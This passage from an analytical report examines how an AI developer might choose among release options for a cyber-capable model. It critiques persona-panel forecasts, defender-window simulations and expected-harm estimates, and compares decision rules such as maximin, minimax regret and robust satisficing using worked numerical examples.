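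The procedure comes from *Scalable Delphi* by Lorenz and Fritz (2026), who also co-wrote *The Oracle's Gambit*. Each persona gives an estimate with reasons, another language model summarises the answers without naming anyone, and the personas revise. To test the method, Lorenz and Fritz hid some published benchmark scores and asked panels to predict them from the rest. GPT-5.1's average error was between 4.5 and 5.7 percentage points on three cybersecurity benchmarks. This is good evidence that the method can predict benchmark scores, but weaker evidence that it can estimate weekly success rates in real security work, where there are no known answers to check against.

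Disagreement among the personas is a poor measure of uncertainty. Lorenz and Fritz gave panels the ransomware questions that Murray and colleagues had put to human experts. In the first round, personas with different job descriptions on the same language model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points per question, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After the personas had seen the summary and revised their answers, the difference between personas fell to 0.5 points, but the difference between models was still 4.4.

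Landolt and colleagues use the spread among their five GPT-5.1 personas, which is between 2 and 8 percentage points, as the uncertainty in each rate. A panel with several language models would probably have given wider distributions.

### What a share of draws means

Only the success rates vary in the Monte Carlo test. The inputs fall into three groups:

- **Sampled.** Each draw contains ten success rates, five for the old AI model and five for the new one. Each comes from a bell curve with the panel's average and spread, cut off at 0 and 100 per cent.
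- **Swept.** The costs of delay and of the defender's actions have no public data behind them, so the researchers tried a range of values. The delay cost ran from 0 to 0.5 a week. For the main results they set both costs at 0.05.
- **Fixed.** The rollout speed, the 48 weeks, the damage per week, the number of flaws and all the rules of the game stay the same in every draw.

For a single flaw, Landolt and colleagues took 150 draws for each step from one AI model to the next and found the best policy in each draw. At every step, a defender-only window was best more often than any other policy.

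| Old and new model | Draws in which a window was best | Sampling error (percentage points) | Median window in weeks (10th to 90th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o to o4-mini | 131 of 150 (87%) | ±5 | 25 (8 to 36) |
| o4-mini to Opus 4.5 | 128 of 150 (85%) | ±6 | 19 (9 to 25) |
| Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 | 120 of 150 (80%) | ±6 | 11 (2 to 15) |
| Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview | 143 of 150 (95%) | ±3 | 12 (9 to 15) |

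The sampling error is the uncertainty that comes from using only 150 draws. For a share p and n draws, the usual 95 per cent margin is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

For p = 0.80 and n = 150 the margin is 0.064, or 6.4 points, so the true share for the step to Opus 4.6 is probably between 74 and 86 per cent. The difference between 85 and 87 per cent is within sampling error, but the difference between 80 and 95 is too large to be chance. With 10,000 draws the margin for the 80 per cent figure would shrink to 0.8 points.

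The share of draws in which a window is best estimates a probability, unlike a share of Commey's evenly spaced cases. The estimate assumes that the game's rules, its fixed values and the panel's distributions are all right. Someone who is 60 per cent confident that they are can conclude only that the chance a window is best is between 57 and 97 per cent. The lower figure, 0.6 × 95 per cent, assumes a window is never best if any of them is wrong. The upper figure adds the other 40 per cent by assuming a window is always best in that case.

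The shares also assume that the laboratory knows the success rates, because the computer finds the best window separately for each draw. A real laboratory has to choose one length without knowing the rates. For the step to Opus 4.6, a laboratory that chose the median of 11 weeks would wait far too long in the draws where the best window is 2 weeks, and might do worse than with an immediate release. A fairer test would apply the 11-week window to all 150 draws and compare its average payoff with that of a public release. Landolt and colleagues don't report this comparison.

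Independent sampling, which Landolt and colleagues describe, also fails to enforce the game's requirement that the new AI model be at least as good as the old one at everything. For Opus 4.5 and 4.6, the panel's averages for testing a patch are 28 and 29 per cent, each with a spread of 6 points, so about 45 per cent of independent draws would make the newer model worse at that task. A persona that overrates one model probably overrates the next one too, so the errors should be correlated. Sampling independently may explain part of the lower share for that step, and it means the shares could be too low as well as too high.

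The number of flaws affects the best window more than any input varied in the draws. With the panel's average rates and two flaws instead of one, the best window for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks. That is twice the median with one flaw and well above the 9 to 15 weeks that most draws gave. The best window for a realistic number of flaws is unknown because the game becomes too large to solve. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, used its early access to Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws, for example.

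The game also assumes that attackers can't get a comparable AI model while the window is open. At Commey's baseline rate, an attacker would have about a 35 per cent chance of finding a substitute within 24 weeks. AISI's estimate that open-weight models trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking also suggests that a substitute could arrive before a 24-week window ends. Each week of delay after a substitute arrives adds to the losses from waiting without protecting anyone.

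The cost of 0.05 a week means that a week's delay is as bad as 5 per cent of a week's damage from a fully exposed flaw. Landolt and colleagues picked this value from the band of costs where the best window is neither zero nor the maximum. They had located that band using invented success rates of 64 and 74 per cent, about twice the panel's highest estimates. With the panel's rates for Mythos Preview, a window stayed best throughout the range of costs they checked, though its length depended on the cost. Before delay is counted, the 24-week window improves the defender's welfare by 3.48 compared with a public release, and the delay cost is 1.2. At a delay cost above 0.145 a week, this window would do worse than an immediate release, although a shorter one might still do better.

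Landolt and colleagues acknowledge that their calibration doesn't give a precise duration. They are more confident that some window is best, which is reasonable for a laboratory that can keep attackers away from the model and loses little by delaying. The game leaves out almost everything that would count against a window, including leaks, a partner list that omits small utilities, and benefits to people who work outside security.

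### Harm multiplied by exposure

Anterola and colleagues wanted to compare the danger thresholds that AI companies set for themselves, which use different wording and often rely on private tests. They translate cyber thresholds into expected yearly harm, because that unit also allows a comparison of release options. For each type of attack,

expected harm = number of attempts × chance of success × damage per success.

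They divide cybercrime into ten types, from password phishing to national-scale sabotage, and estimate what a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to each. For ransomware attacks on large companies, for example, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume the AI adds 10 per cent. Mythos Preview completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in 6 of 10 trials, so they assume 60 per cent of the 5,000 extra attempts succeed, at $4 million each, which adds $12 billion a year. The total for all ten types is $67.9 billion if anyone can use the model through a public API.

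They then multiply the result by an exposure factor for each release option. The factor combines five judgements: how many attackers get access, how much of the AI's ability they can use, how fast they can use it, how often the provider fails to detect them, and how much leaks through theft or insiders. Open weights have a factor of 2 for every kind of attacker. For vetted access, the factor ranges from 0.001 for unskilled criminals, who would rarely pass an identity check, to 0.09 for state agencies, which can pose as legitimate customers.

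The attempts, success rates and damages in the starting year have to match a known total, which Anterola and colleagues set at $500 billion. That figure comes from *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026), which reviews 27 earlier estimates and builds its own from a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals, and data on security spending. The total consists of about $200 billion in losses to individuals, $200 billion in losses to businesses, and $100 billion of spending on defence, with a 90 per cent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It leaves out stolen intellectual property and damaged reputations, which Lukosiute and colleagues consider too hard to measure.

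The two papers aren't fully compatible, because Anterola and colleagues divide the whole $500 billion among successful attacks, although a fifth of it is spending on prevention. They treat the figure as an order of magnitude and repeat the calculation at both ends of the interval. The last three columns give the added harm in billions of dollars a year.

| Release option | Exposure factor | Baseline $100bn | Baseline $500bn | Baseline $1tn |
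|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 2 | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public API | 1 | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| API with stronger safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Vetted access | 0.001 to 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | about 0 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

### What survives the range of baselines

Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference level of $1 billion a year, borrowed from a Californian law that uses the amount for single incidents. To stay below it, a release option would need an exposure factor of at most

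1 / 67.9 = 0.0147,

or about 1.5 per cent of public API exposure. This target depends entirely on the baseline. At $100 billion, the added harm under a public API is $13.6 billion and the target becomes 7.4 per cent. At $1 trillion it is 0.74 per cent. An auditor who found that a company's checks let through 3 per cent of public exposure would pass the company at the low baseline and fail it at the other two.

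Open weights and public APIs, even those with stronger filters, still exceed $1 billion a year at every baseline in the interval. An ordinary public API would stay under $1 billion only if the baseline were below about $7.4 billion, less than half of the $16.6 billion in losses that victims reported to the FBI in 2024.

The added harm from vetted access stays below $1 billion at all three baselines, but only narrowly at the $1 trillion baseline. The average exposure factor for vetted access, weighted by the harm from each kind of attacker, is about 0.47 per cent. The added harm would reach $1 billion if the true factor were 16 times as high at the low baseline, 3.2 times as high at the central one, or 1.6 times as high at $1 trillion. Anterola and colleagues have no measurements to support any of the factors and say this result is sensitive to calibration. They want independent auditors to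 measure how often identity checks fail, how often users get around safeguards and how secure the weights are.

The order of the options also stays the same at every baseline, but only because the baseline multiplies all of them equally. The exposure factors determine the order, and they come from the researchers' own judgement. Like Murray and colleagues' models, this one leaves out AI that helps defenders, so wider access can only add harm. Anterola and colleagues test the effect of this omission by removing up to 75 per cent of the added harm from the most common crimes, such as phishing, which lowers the public API figure to $30.7 billion. This doesn't test the ranking, because it applies a single discount to the total and ignores the extra defenders that open weights might reach. For open weights to cause no more harm than a public API at the central baseline, those extra defenders would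 have to prevent another $67.9 billion of harm a year.

Some of the assumptions behind the $67.9 billion matter as much as the baseline:

- **Common crimes dominate.** If the AI never completed the simulated network attack, the estimate would still be $49.9 billion, because most of it comes from assumed increases in phishing, fraud and simple malware. So a weaker AI model would also fail the $1 billion test under a public API. Compared with such a model, Mythos Preview adds about $18 billion, and the exposure target for that marginal risk would be 5.6 per cent.
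- **Only new attempts benefit.** The higher success rates apply to the extra attempts and not to the crimes that people would have attempted anyway. If existing criminals used the AI and reached the same success rates, the six types of attack that account for nearly all of the estimate would add about $164 billion.
- **A success rate has two values.** Multiplying the chances for each stage of a network attack, mostly taken from the study by Murray and colleagues, gives 8.4 per cent instead of 60. Anterola and colleagues point out this sevenfold gap themselves. Using the lower value would reduce the total to about $52 billion.

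None of these changes would bring losses from a public API below $1 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues calculate that this threshold corresponds to only a 0.2 per cent rise in cybercrime at the central baseline. They also warn that the data are too incomplete to detect such increases directly, so nobody could use yearly loss figures to check whether a release had exceeded the threshold.

Anterola and colleagues say that the calculation "does not determine release decisions" and that nobody should use its values for that purpose without independent validation. They think it can help decide where to set capability thresholds and what auditors should measure. Under their proposal, a company would have to strengthen its safeguards once its AI completes the simulated network attack at a fixed computing budget, in enough trials to rule out a success rate of zero. This trigger doesn't use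 the dollar figures. They also tried the method on biological weapons but stopped before producing a harm figure, because there are no past attacks of that kind from which to estimate the inputs.

### Point values where a distribution would matter

Anterola and colleagues use a point value for every input to their estimate: attempts, success rates, damages and exposure factors. The baseline has an interval, but they use only its two ends and the central figure. Although the formula contains probabilities, the result is a deterministic analysis of three scenarios. They leave Monte Carlo sampling to later work.

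Sampling would matter most for vetted access. Suppose an analyst accepts the $500 billion baseline and the central estimate of $0.32 billion, but is only 90 per cent sure that the exposure factors are right to within a factor of ten in either direction. If this uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the average added harm is about $0.84 billion, because the few draws with very weak checks contribute most of the total. The chance of exceeding $1 billion is about one in five, although the central estimate alone would suggest a threefold margin.

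## Turning scenario results into a ranking

A developer with a table of scenario results and no probabilities still has to choose a release option. The invented table below shows that the choice can depend heavily on the rule for combining the columns. The numbers are losses, so lower is better, and zero is the best result on the scale. They include harm from misuse and benefits that people miss out on. The scenarios differ in when attackers, but not most defenders, get a substitute for the model.

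| Release option | No substitute | Late substitute | Early substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Defender-first window | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Open weights | 10 | 4 | 0 |

Open weights rank last if attackers would otherwise have nothing comparable, but first if attackers get a substitute early, because the weights equip defenders.

One option dominates another if it does at least as well in every scenario and better in at least one. Manski (2026) notes in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* that decision theorists agree that nobody should choose a dominated option. This doesn't rule out any of the three options here, because each beats each of the others in at least one scenario.

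### Three rules, three answers

The maximin rule maximises the minimum benefit, which for losses means choosing the option with the smallest worst loss. The worst losses are 6 for vetted access, 7 for the window and 10 for open weights, so vetted access is the maximin choice.

The minimax regret rule compares each option with the best one available in the same scenario. The regret of option a in scenario s is

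regret(a, s) = loss(a, s) − smallest loss of any option in s.

The analyst finds each option's largest regret and chooses the option with the smallest one. The statistician Leonard Savage suggested this rule in 1951 because he thought maximin was too pessimistic (Dominitz and Manski, 2025, *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*).

Equal weighting treats the scenarios as equally likely and compares average losses.

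| Release option | Regret, no substitute | Regret, late substitute | Regret, early substitute | Largest regret | Worst loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 0 | 2 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 5.67 |
| Defender-first window | 2 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 7 | 5.00 |
| Open weights | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 10 | 4.67 |

Minimax regret selects the window, and equal weighting selects open weights. The same nine numbers can put any of the three options first, so an analyst who reports only one ranking has determined which option ranks first by choosing the rule.

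### What changes each answer

"No substitute" covers two cases: attackers who look for a substitute and fail, and attackers who never look. Listing these cases separately gives the table two identical columns, because the losses are the same in both. With equal weight on each column, the average loss becomes 5.5 for vetted access, 5.5 for the window and 6 for open weights. Open weights have gone from best to worst, although nobody has learned anything new about attackers.

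Equal weighting assumes that cases are equally likely if there is no reason to favour any of them. This works for the six faces of a die, but there is no single natural way to divide the possibilities for a model release into scenarios. An advantage of the rule is that it is easy to challenge. With three scenarios, a reader can see that each has a probability of one third and put in a different number.

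Maximin and minimax regret give the same answers after the split, because repeating a column doesn't change the largest number in any row. But minimax regret is sensitive to the list of options. Suppose the developer adds a fourth option, keeping the model in-house, with losses of 0, 20 and 20. The lowest loss in the no-substitute scenario falls from 5 to 0, which adds 5 to every other option's regret in that scenario. The largest regrets are now 6 for vetted access, 7 for the window, 10 for open weights and 20 for in-house use. Adding in-house use, which ranks last under minimax regret, has changed the rule's choice from the window to vetted access.

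Defenders of the rule can reply that the new option shows what was achievable. If the developer could have avoided all loss in the no-substitute scenario, a loss of 7 there is a bigger mistake than it seemed. This view is coherent, but it means two developers with the same evidence about vetted access and the window could choose differently because one had listed an option that neither would use. Removing dominated options first wouldn't help, because in-house use is the best option in one scenario.

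Maximin has a different weakness, because its choice can depend on harm the developer can't affect. Suppose a rival's model causes 10 units of harm in the early-substitute scenario whatever the developer does. The losses in that column become 16, 13 and 10, and maximin now selects open weights. The order under the other two rules doesn't change, because it depends only on differences between options. An analyst could fix this by subtracting the unavoidable loss from each column, but if that means the loss under the best available option, the result is minimax regret.

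The next table shows which option each rule selects after each change to the original table.

| Change | Maximin | Minimax regret | Equal weighting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Vetted access | Window | Open weights |
| Repeat the no-substitute column | Vetted access | Window | Vetted access and window tie |
| Add in-house use (0, 20, 20) | Vetted access | Vetted access | Open weights |
| Add 10 to every early-substitute loss | Open weights | Window | Open weights |

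Maximin also ignores everything except the worst case. It would prefer a service with losses of 9, 9 and 9 to open weights with losses of 10, 4 and 0, although the service is only slightly better in one scenario and much worse in the other two. The rule is most attractive when the worst outcome is an irreversible catastrophe, because many people would accept a steady loss to avoid one. It also requires less information than the other rules, because an analyst only has to rank the outcomes, without deciding whether a loss of 10 is twice as bad as a loss of 5.

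### Break-even probabilities

Instead of choosing a rule, an analyst can work out which probabilities would make each option the best. It is simplest to leave out the late-substitute scenario at first. Let p be the chance that attackers get no substitute, so that 1 − p is the chance that they get one early. The expected losses are

- vetted access: 5p + 6(1 − p) = 6 − p
- defender-first window: 7p + 3(1 − p) = 3 + 4p
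- open weights: 10p

Open weights and the window are equal when 10p = 3 + 4p, which gives p = 0.5. The window and vetted access are equal when 3 + 4p = 6 − p, which gives p = 0.6. Open weights are therefore best if p is below 0.5, the window if p is between 0.5 and 0.6, and vetted access if p is above 0.6.

Experts need to agree only on which of these ranges contains p. If one expert estimates p at 45 per cent and another at 65, p is the number to investigate.

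If the late-substitute scenario has probability r, the break-even values of p become (3 − 2r)/6 and (3 − 2r)/5. When r is 0.3, open weights are best if p is below 0.40, and vetted access is best if p is above 0.48. When r is above 0.75, open weights are best however the remaining probability is divided between the other two scenarios.

Near a break-even point, choosing the wrong option adds little expected loss. At p = 0.5, open weights and the window both have an expected loss of 5, and vetted access has 5.5. But at p = 0.9, open weights have an expected loss of 9, compared with 5.1 for vetted access. So a rough estimate of p that is clearly on one side of the break-even point is more useful than a precise estimate close to that point.

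The window is best in only a tenth of the range of p, but for any p from 0.3 to 0.7 its expected loss is at most 1.2 above that of the best option. The largest gap is 1.7 for open weights and 2.7 for vetted access. The main argument for choosing by regret is that it limits the extra loss from a mistake, even if the option it selects is seldom the best one.

### The case for using one probability

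Supporters of expected utility theory think developers should estimate p as well as they can and choose the option with the lowest expected loss. They point out that anyone who chooses acts as if some probability were true. A company that selects vetted access from these three options is acting as if p were at least 0.6. If it thinks p is 0.05, it has accepted an expected loss of 5.95 when the expected loss from open weights was 0.5. Maximin selects vetted access anyway because it does not use evidence about p.

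*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) quotes the philosopher John Broome's advice on climate policy, which is to keep to expected value and "do your best with probabilities and values." Against this, the paper sets a worry that motivates many people who study deep uncertainty, which is that the best option under a best guess may be a bad one under other probabilities that the evidence also allows. For example, if the best guess for p is 0.48, open weights beat the window by only 0.12 (4.80 against 4.92), but if p is really 0.70, they do worse than the window by 1.2.

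Someone who uses expected loss can reply that the guess for p could also be wrong in the other direction. If p is 0.26, open weights beat the window by 1.44. If p is equally likely to be 0.26 or 0.70, the average advantage is again 0.12, because expected loss is linear in p. The worry about robustness matters only if large losses are worse than their values in the table, in which case the analyst should raise those values.

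Savage similarly argued that uncertainty about a probability just gives another probability. Someone who thinks there is a three-in-four chance that the right value of p is 0.3, and a one-in-four chance that it is 0.7, has an overall p of 0.4.

Not every choice implies a probability, though. Suppose the developer could also offer a monitored API with a loss of 5.6 in both scenarios. No single option dominates it, yet it is not the best choice at any value of p. It comes closest at p = 0.6, where the window and vetted access each have an expected loss of 5.4. So a company that chose the API would not be acting as if any probability were true. Defenders of expected utility can reply that the company could draw lots, with an 80 per cent chance of vetted access and a 20 per cent chance of the window, for an expected loss of 5.4 in both scenarios. That is a good reply for someone willing to gamble,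 but a board of directors would find it hard to explain a random choice to the victims of an attack.

Manski has a more practical version of mixing, in which a planner gives different treatments to different people. If one treatment might be better or worse than another, dividing the population between them limits the damage from being wrong. With only vetted access and open weights to choose from, the largest regret is 6 for vetted access and 5 for open weights. Under minimax regret, the share that should receive open weights is

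6 / (6 + 5) = 55 per cent,

which would reduce the largest regret to about 2.7. But Manski's result assumes that one person's treatment doesn't affect anyone else, and open weights fail this condition completely, because anybody who downloads them can pass them on. A developer could split its customers between stricter and looser safety filters on a hosted model, but it can't publish weights to 55 per cent of the world.

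### How far the evidence narrows the range

Economists call a quantity partially identified when the data and credible assumptions narrow it to a range of values but not to a single one. Manski argues that, to get a single number, researchers often add an assumption they can't defend, and he calls the result "incredible certitude". He also proposed a "law of decreasing credibility", which holds that conclusions become less credible as the assumptions behind them become stronger.

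For a release decision, suppose p is the share of criminal groups that have no substitute, and the total loss is the average over the groups. Investigators can establish whether 70 of 100 groups have a substitute, and find that 49 of them do not. They know nothing about the other 30. If all 30 have a substitute, p is 49 per cent, and if none does, p is 79 per cent. This range includes both break-even points.

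The usual shortcut is to assume that the hidden groups resemble the observed ones, which gives p = 70 per cent and selects vetted access. But vetted access is best whenever p is above 60 per cent, which requires only that at least 12 of the 30 hidden groups have no substitute. People can debate that claim directly, and they might well doubt it, because groups that evade investigators are probably more skilled and better equipped than those that don't.

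Investigating ten times as many groups wouldn't narrow the range if 30 per cent of them stayed hidden. Dominitz and Manski give an extreme example from polling. In May 2024, 54.4 per cent of respondents to a US election poll supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4 per cent of those approached had answered. Without assumptions about everyone else, his support could have been anywhere from 0.7 to 99.4 per cent. Pollsters publish a figure near the middle because they assume that people who don't answer are like those who do.

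Evidence about a release is always incomplete, because nobody can observe what would have happened if the developer had chosen another option. A company that sold API access for a year has no data on how that year would have gone with open weights. Comparisons with other models can narrow the range of plausible outcomes, but only if people accept that the models and circumstances were similar enough.

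Dominitz and Manski see no sign that AI systems based on current machine learning will handle this kind of problem better than people. The studies they reviewed usually fill gaps by generating artificial data on the assumption that the missing cases resemble the observed ones. They don't rule out a different kind of AI that reasons about uncertainty in ways people can't yet imagine. Their argument concerns missing data in general, but it is a reason for caution about using panels of language models to estimate attack success rates. If the evidence doesn't determine the rate, a panel's agreement on one number comes from an assumption somewhere in the models or the instructions.

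In their view, intelligent decision-making consists largely of drawing up a realistic list of possibilities. If the analyst shortens the list in the three-scenario table by leaving out the no-substitute scenario, open weights dominate both other options and the decision looks easy. A list can also be too long. With enough far-fetched scenarios, almost no option is dominated, and maximin depends on whichever scenario is most absurd.

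### Choosing with a range of probabilities

Suppose the evidence supports only a range for p, from 0.3 to 0.7. *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) studies a rule for choosing with such a set of probabilities. The analyst computes each option's expected loss under every probability in the set and chooses the option whose highest expected loss is lowest.

| Release option | Expected loss at p = 0.3 | Expected loss at p = 0.7 | Worst expected loss |
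|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted access | 5.7 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| Defender-first window | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |
| Open weights | 3.0 | 7.0 | 7.0 |

Vetted access is best under this rule, by 0.1. The rule is the same as minimising expected loss if the range contains only one value, and the same as maximin if the range runs from 0 to 1. It therefore becomes gradually less pessimistic than maximin as evidence narrows the range.

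The argument for the rule comes from how people treat unknown odds. If one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions, many people would rather bet on the first, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because red and black would both have to be less than 50 per cent likely in the second urn. The preference makes sense with a set of probabilities, which allows for either colour being rare there.

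Gilboa and Schmeidler proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy certain conditions acts as if they were using this rule with some set of probabilities. One condition is that a person indifferent between two gambles finds any mixture of them at least as good as either. Another is that mixing each gamble with the same sure outcome doesn't change which one the person prefers. The theorem doesn't show that a developer should apply the rule to the range of probabilities it got from its evidence, even though these conditions are appealing. Manski notes more generally that such theorems are ways to interpret patterns of choice, and the probabilities in them need not match anything in the real world.

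Only the extremes of the range affect the ranking, which is an obvious weakness. If the upper limit drops from 0.70 to 0.65, the window's worst expected loss falls to 5.6, and the window replaces vetted access as the preferred option. Mogensen and Thorstad compare the set of probabilities to a committee, and object that one or two extreme members can decide the outcome while the moderate ones are ignored.

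The philosopher Isaac Levi developed a more permissive rule from ideas in *On indeterminate probabilities* (1974). An option is admissible if it has the lowest expected loss under at least one probability in the set. All three options are admissible when p can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.7. If the range is 0.55 to 0.7, the rule excludes only open weights.

The two rules can disagree about the monitored API, which has a loss of 5.6 whether or not attackers get a substitute. Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule selects it when p is between 0.3 and 0.7, because 5.6 is below the worst expected loss of each other option. Levi's rule excludes it, because at every value of p some other option is better. A third rule, maximality, would allow it, because it excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability, and no single alternative beats the API throughout the range. *Extensions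 of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons*, by Schervish, Seidenfeld, Levi and colleagues, contrasts the three rules and shows how much a method can miss when it compares options only in pairs. Levi has the stronger case here, because a company that chose the API could not name any credible probability that would justify it. That might not matter to a company whose top priority was having the same loss in both scenarios.

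The main objection to Levi's rule is that it excludes too little. Mogensen and Thorstad object that an option can pass because one probability in the set favours it, even if it does badly under all the others. Levi suggested breaking ties between admissible options by comparing their worst outcomes, which would select vetted access here. *Distinguishing indeterminate belief from “risk-averse” preferences* (2007) finds this tie-break plausible but disputes Levi's view that it is a harmless addition. In the example, the tie-break alone determines the choice, because all three options pass the first test.

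### Options that are good enough

Another approach is to choose the option that gives acceptable results in as many circumstances as possible. Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, call this robust satisficing and recommend it for cases where seeking the best option would be self-deception. Lempert and colleagues associate the same rule with Robust Decision Making.

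The answer depends on what counts as acceptable. The table shows in how many of the three scenarios each option stays within the limit.

| Largest acceptable loss | Vetted access | Defender-first window | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Open weights are best if the limit is 4, and vetted access is best if it is 6. This rule works well when the limit has a reason behind it, such as a law or the size of an emergency fund. If the analyst can move the limit freely, they can easily get the result they prefer.

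Lempert and colleagues usually count an option as acceptable if it has little regret, meaning it is close to the best available. Mogensen and Thorstad argue for a fixed limit instead, because whether an option passes a regret limit depends on which other options are listed. In the example, the window is the only option with a regret of 3 or less in all three scenarios. After the developer adds in-house use to the list, the window passes in only two scenarios and ties with open weights.

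They explain their preference by treating each probability in the set as a voter. Under a rule by the management scientist Martin Starr, each probability votes for the single best option, and the option with the most votes wins. If the values of p from 0 to 1 all vote, open weights get 50 per cent, vetted access 40 and the window 10. But if the company lists open weights twice, with slightly different licences, the two versions could get about 25 per cent each, and vetted access would win. In robust satisficing with a fixed limit, each probability votes for every option that is acceptable at that probability, so near-identical options don't take votes from each other. Commey's method of counting which policy comes first most often is open to the same vote-splitting as Starr's rule.

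Mogensen and Thorstad also think that a fixed limit suits catastrophes better than regret does. A climate disaster that nobody could have prevented would still be a disaster, even though regret would be zero because no option would have done better. This is true, but the argument is weaker for comparing release options, because a disaster that happens under every option makes them all fail and so gives no reason to prefer one.

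A deeper problem is that counting scenarios weights them equally, so splitting "no substitute" into two columns changes the count. Mogensen and Thorstad concede that this looks like assigning probabilities implicitly, because exactly one scenario will turn out to be true. They find the method easier to defend when it counts probabilities in a set. A supporter can then say that no member of the set is the true one, so a measure of how many members favour an option isn't itself a probability. But people who use the method often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that one of them is true.

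There is little evidence on whether these tools improve decisions. Mogensen and Thorstad point out that the tools are new and meant for policies with effects over many decades, so nobody has yet seen the long-run results. They conclude that the case for robust satisficing must rest mainly on whether the rule seems reasonable.

### When to leave the ranking incomplete

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* distinguishes two standards for ranking options. Choosing one option over another is objectively rational if its expected utility is at least as high under every probability in the set considered. This often leaves two options unranked. The choice is subjectively rational if the option's lowest expected utility across the set is at least as high as the other's, as in Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule, which ranks every pair.

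The first standard suits an analyst who is writing for other people. Suppose the evidence puts p between 0.55 and 0.80. Open weights have a higher expected loss than the other two options throughout this range, so the analyst can rank them last. The window is better than vetted access when p is below 0.6 and worse when it is above, so the analyst should leave these two unranked and give the break-even point. Ranking them would add a preference about caution that readers may not share and could mistake for a finding.

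An incomplete ranking isn't always the right result. If p is between 0.58 and 0.62, the expected losses of vetted access and the window never differ by more than 0.1, and the analyst can report the two options as nearly equal. If the range lies entirely on one side of every break-even point, the ranking is complete without any further rule. Leaving options unranked for a while also makes sense if a study could soon narrow the range, provided that the loss from waiting doesn't exceed the loss the study could prevent.

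The company has to decide, because not deciding means keeping the model in-house, with a loss of 0 or 20 in the example. It needs a rule for choosing among the remaining options, and it can state that rule before it sees the results. Starting with vetted access would let it publish the weights later, but if attackers get a substitute early, the delay leaves defenders unprotected. Manski says a planner who chooses among undominated options can call the choice reasonable but not optimal. That is a reason for the developer to publish the rule and the break-even probabilities along with the decision, so that someone who believes p is 0.3 can see why they would have chosen differently.

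## Why the two methods can rank the same options differently

Two teams can start from the same facts about a release and recommend different options, one using a scenario table and the other a sampled model. Analysts call it a rank reversal when a change of assumption, method or list of options changes which of two options comes out ahead. Some reversals reflect a real difference between the methods, but many come from a modelling choice that either team could have made, and a short calculation can often identify that choice.

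### Uncertainty that the options share

Reichert and Borsuk (2005), in *Does high forecast uncertainty preclude effective decision support?*, explain that predictions in environmental modelling are often so uncertain that the range of outcomes under each policy is wider than the difference between the policies, so the choice of policy seems to matter little.

For a cybercrime baseline between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year, Anterola and colleagues estimate that AI would add $27 billion to $272 billion in harm with open weights and $14 billion to $136 billion with a public API. In their model, open weights always cause twice as much harm as the API, so the large overlap between the two ranges does not mean that the API might be the more harmful option.

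The reason is that the model multiplies one unknown total, H, by an exposure factor s for each option. The difference in harm between two options is

(s₁ − s₂) × H,

which has the same sign for every positive H. An analyst can therefore be wrong about H by a factor of ten and still rank the options correctly, as long as the exposure factors are in the right order.

Suppose an API release causes less harm than open weights at any given baseline harm, H. A scenario table shows this if each row applies one value of H to every option, but a sampled model can miss it if the computer mistakenly draws a separate baseline for each option. For example, if the baseline follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, with 90 per cent of it between $100 billion and $1 trillion, some draws pair a high baseline for the API with a low one for open weights. The API then comes out as more harmful in about 24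 per cent of draws, when the correct figure is zero. The analyst should use each draw for all the options and report the distribution of the difference between them, because the options' separate ranges can overlap even when one option is more harmful in every draw.

### Break-even harm

The total stops cancelling once benefits count. Suppose a public API brings $10 billion a year in benefits and has an exposure factor of 1, while vetted access brings $4 billion and has a factor of 0.05. If H is the yearly harm under the API, in billions of dollars, the net benefits are

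- public API: 10 − H
- vetted access: 4 − 0.05H

The API and vetted access break even when the harm H = 6/0.95, or about $6.3 billion. The API is better below that figure, and vetted access is better above it.

Anterola and colleagues' estimates of harm from a public API range from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion. All are above the break-even harm of $6.3 billion, so with these benefits vetted access would rank higher at every baseline. But if the API's benefits were $50 billion, the break-even harm would rise to about $48 billion, and the API would rank higher at the low baseline but lower at the central one. The ranking therefore depends as much on the size of the benefits as on the size of the harm, and their model leaves benefits out.

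The two methods can now rank the options differently. Suppose an analyst's best guess for H is $5 billion, and the analyst is 90 per cent sure that H is within a factor of five of that guess. With the same kind of bell curve as before, the average of H is about $8.1 billion, because the few very high values pull it up. The table compares the options in three ways, using the original benefits of $10 billion and $4 billion.

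| Comparison | Public API | Vetted access |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit at the best guess, in billions | $5.0 | $3.75 |
| Average net benefit over the draws, in billions | $1.9 | $3.6 |
| Share of draws in which the option is better | 59% | 41% |

A scenario team that considered only a central case would recommend the API, as would a sampling team that counted which option won more draws. A sampling team that compared averages would recommend vetted access, because the API wins slightly more often but loses by much more when it loses. Vetted access is therefore the better choice for a developer who cares about the average result.

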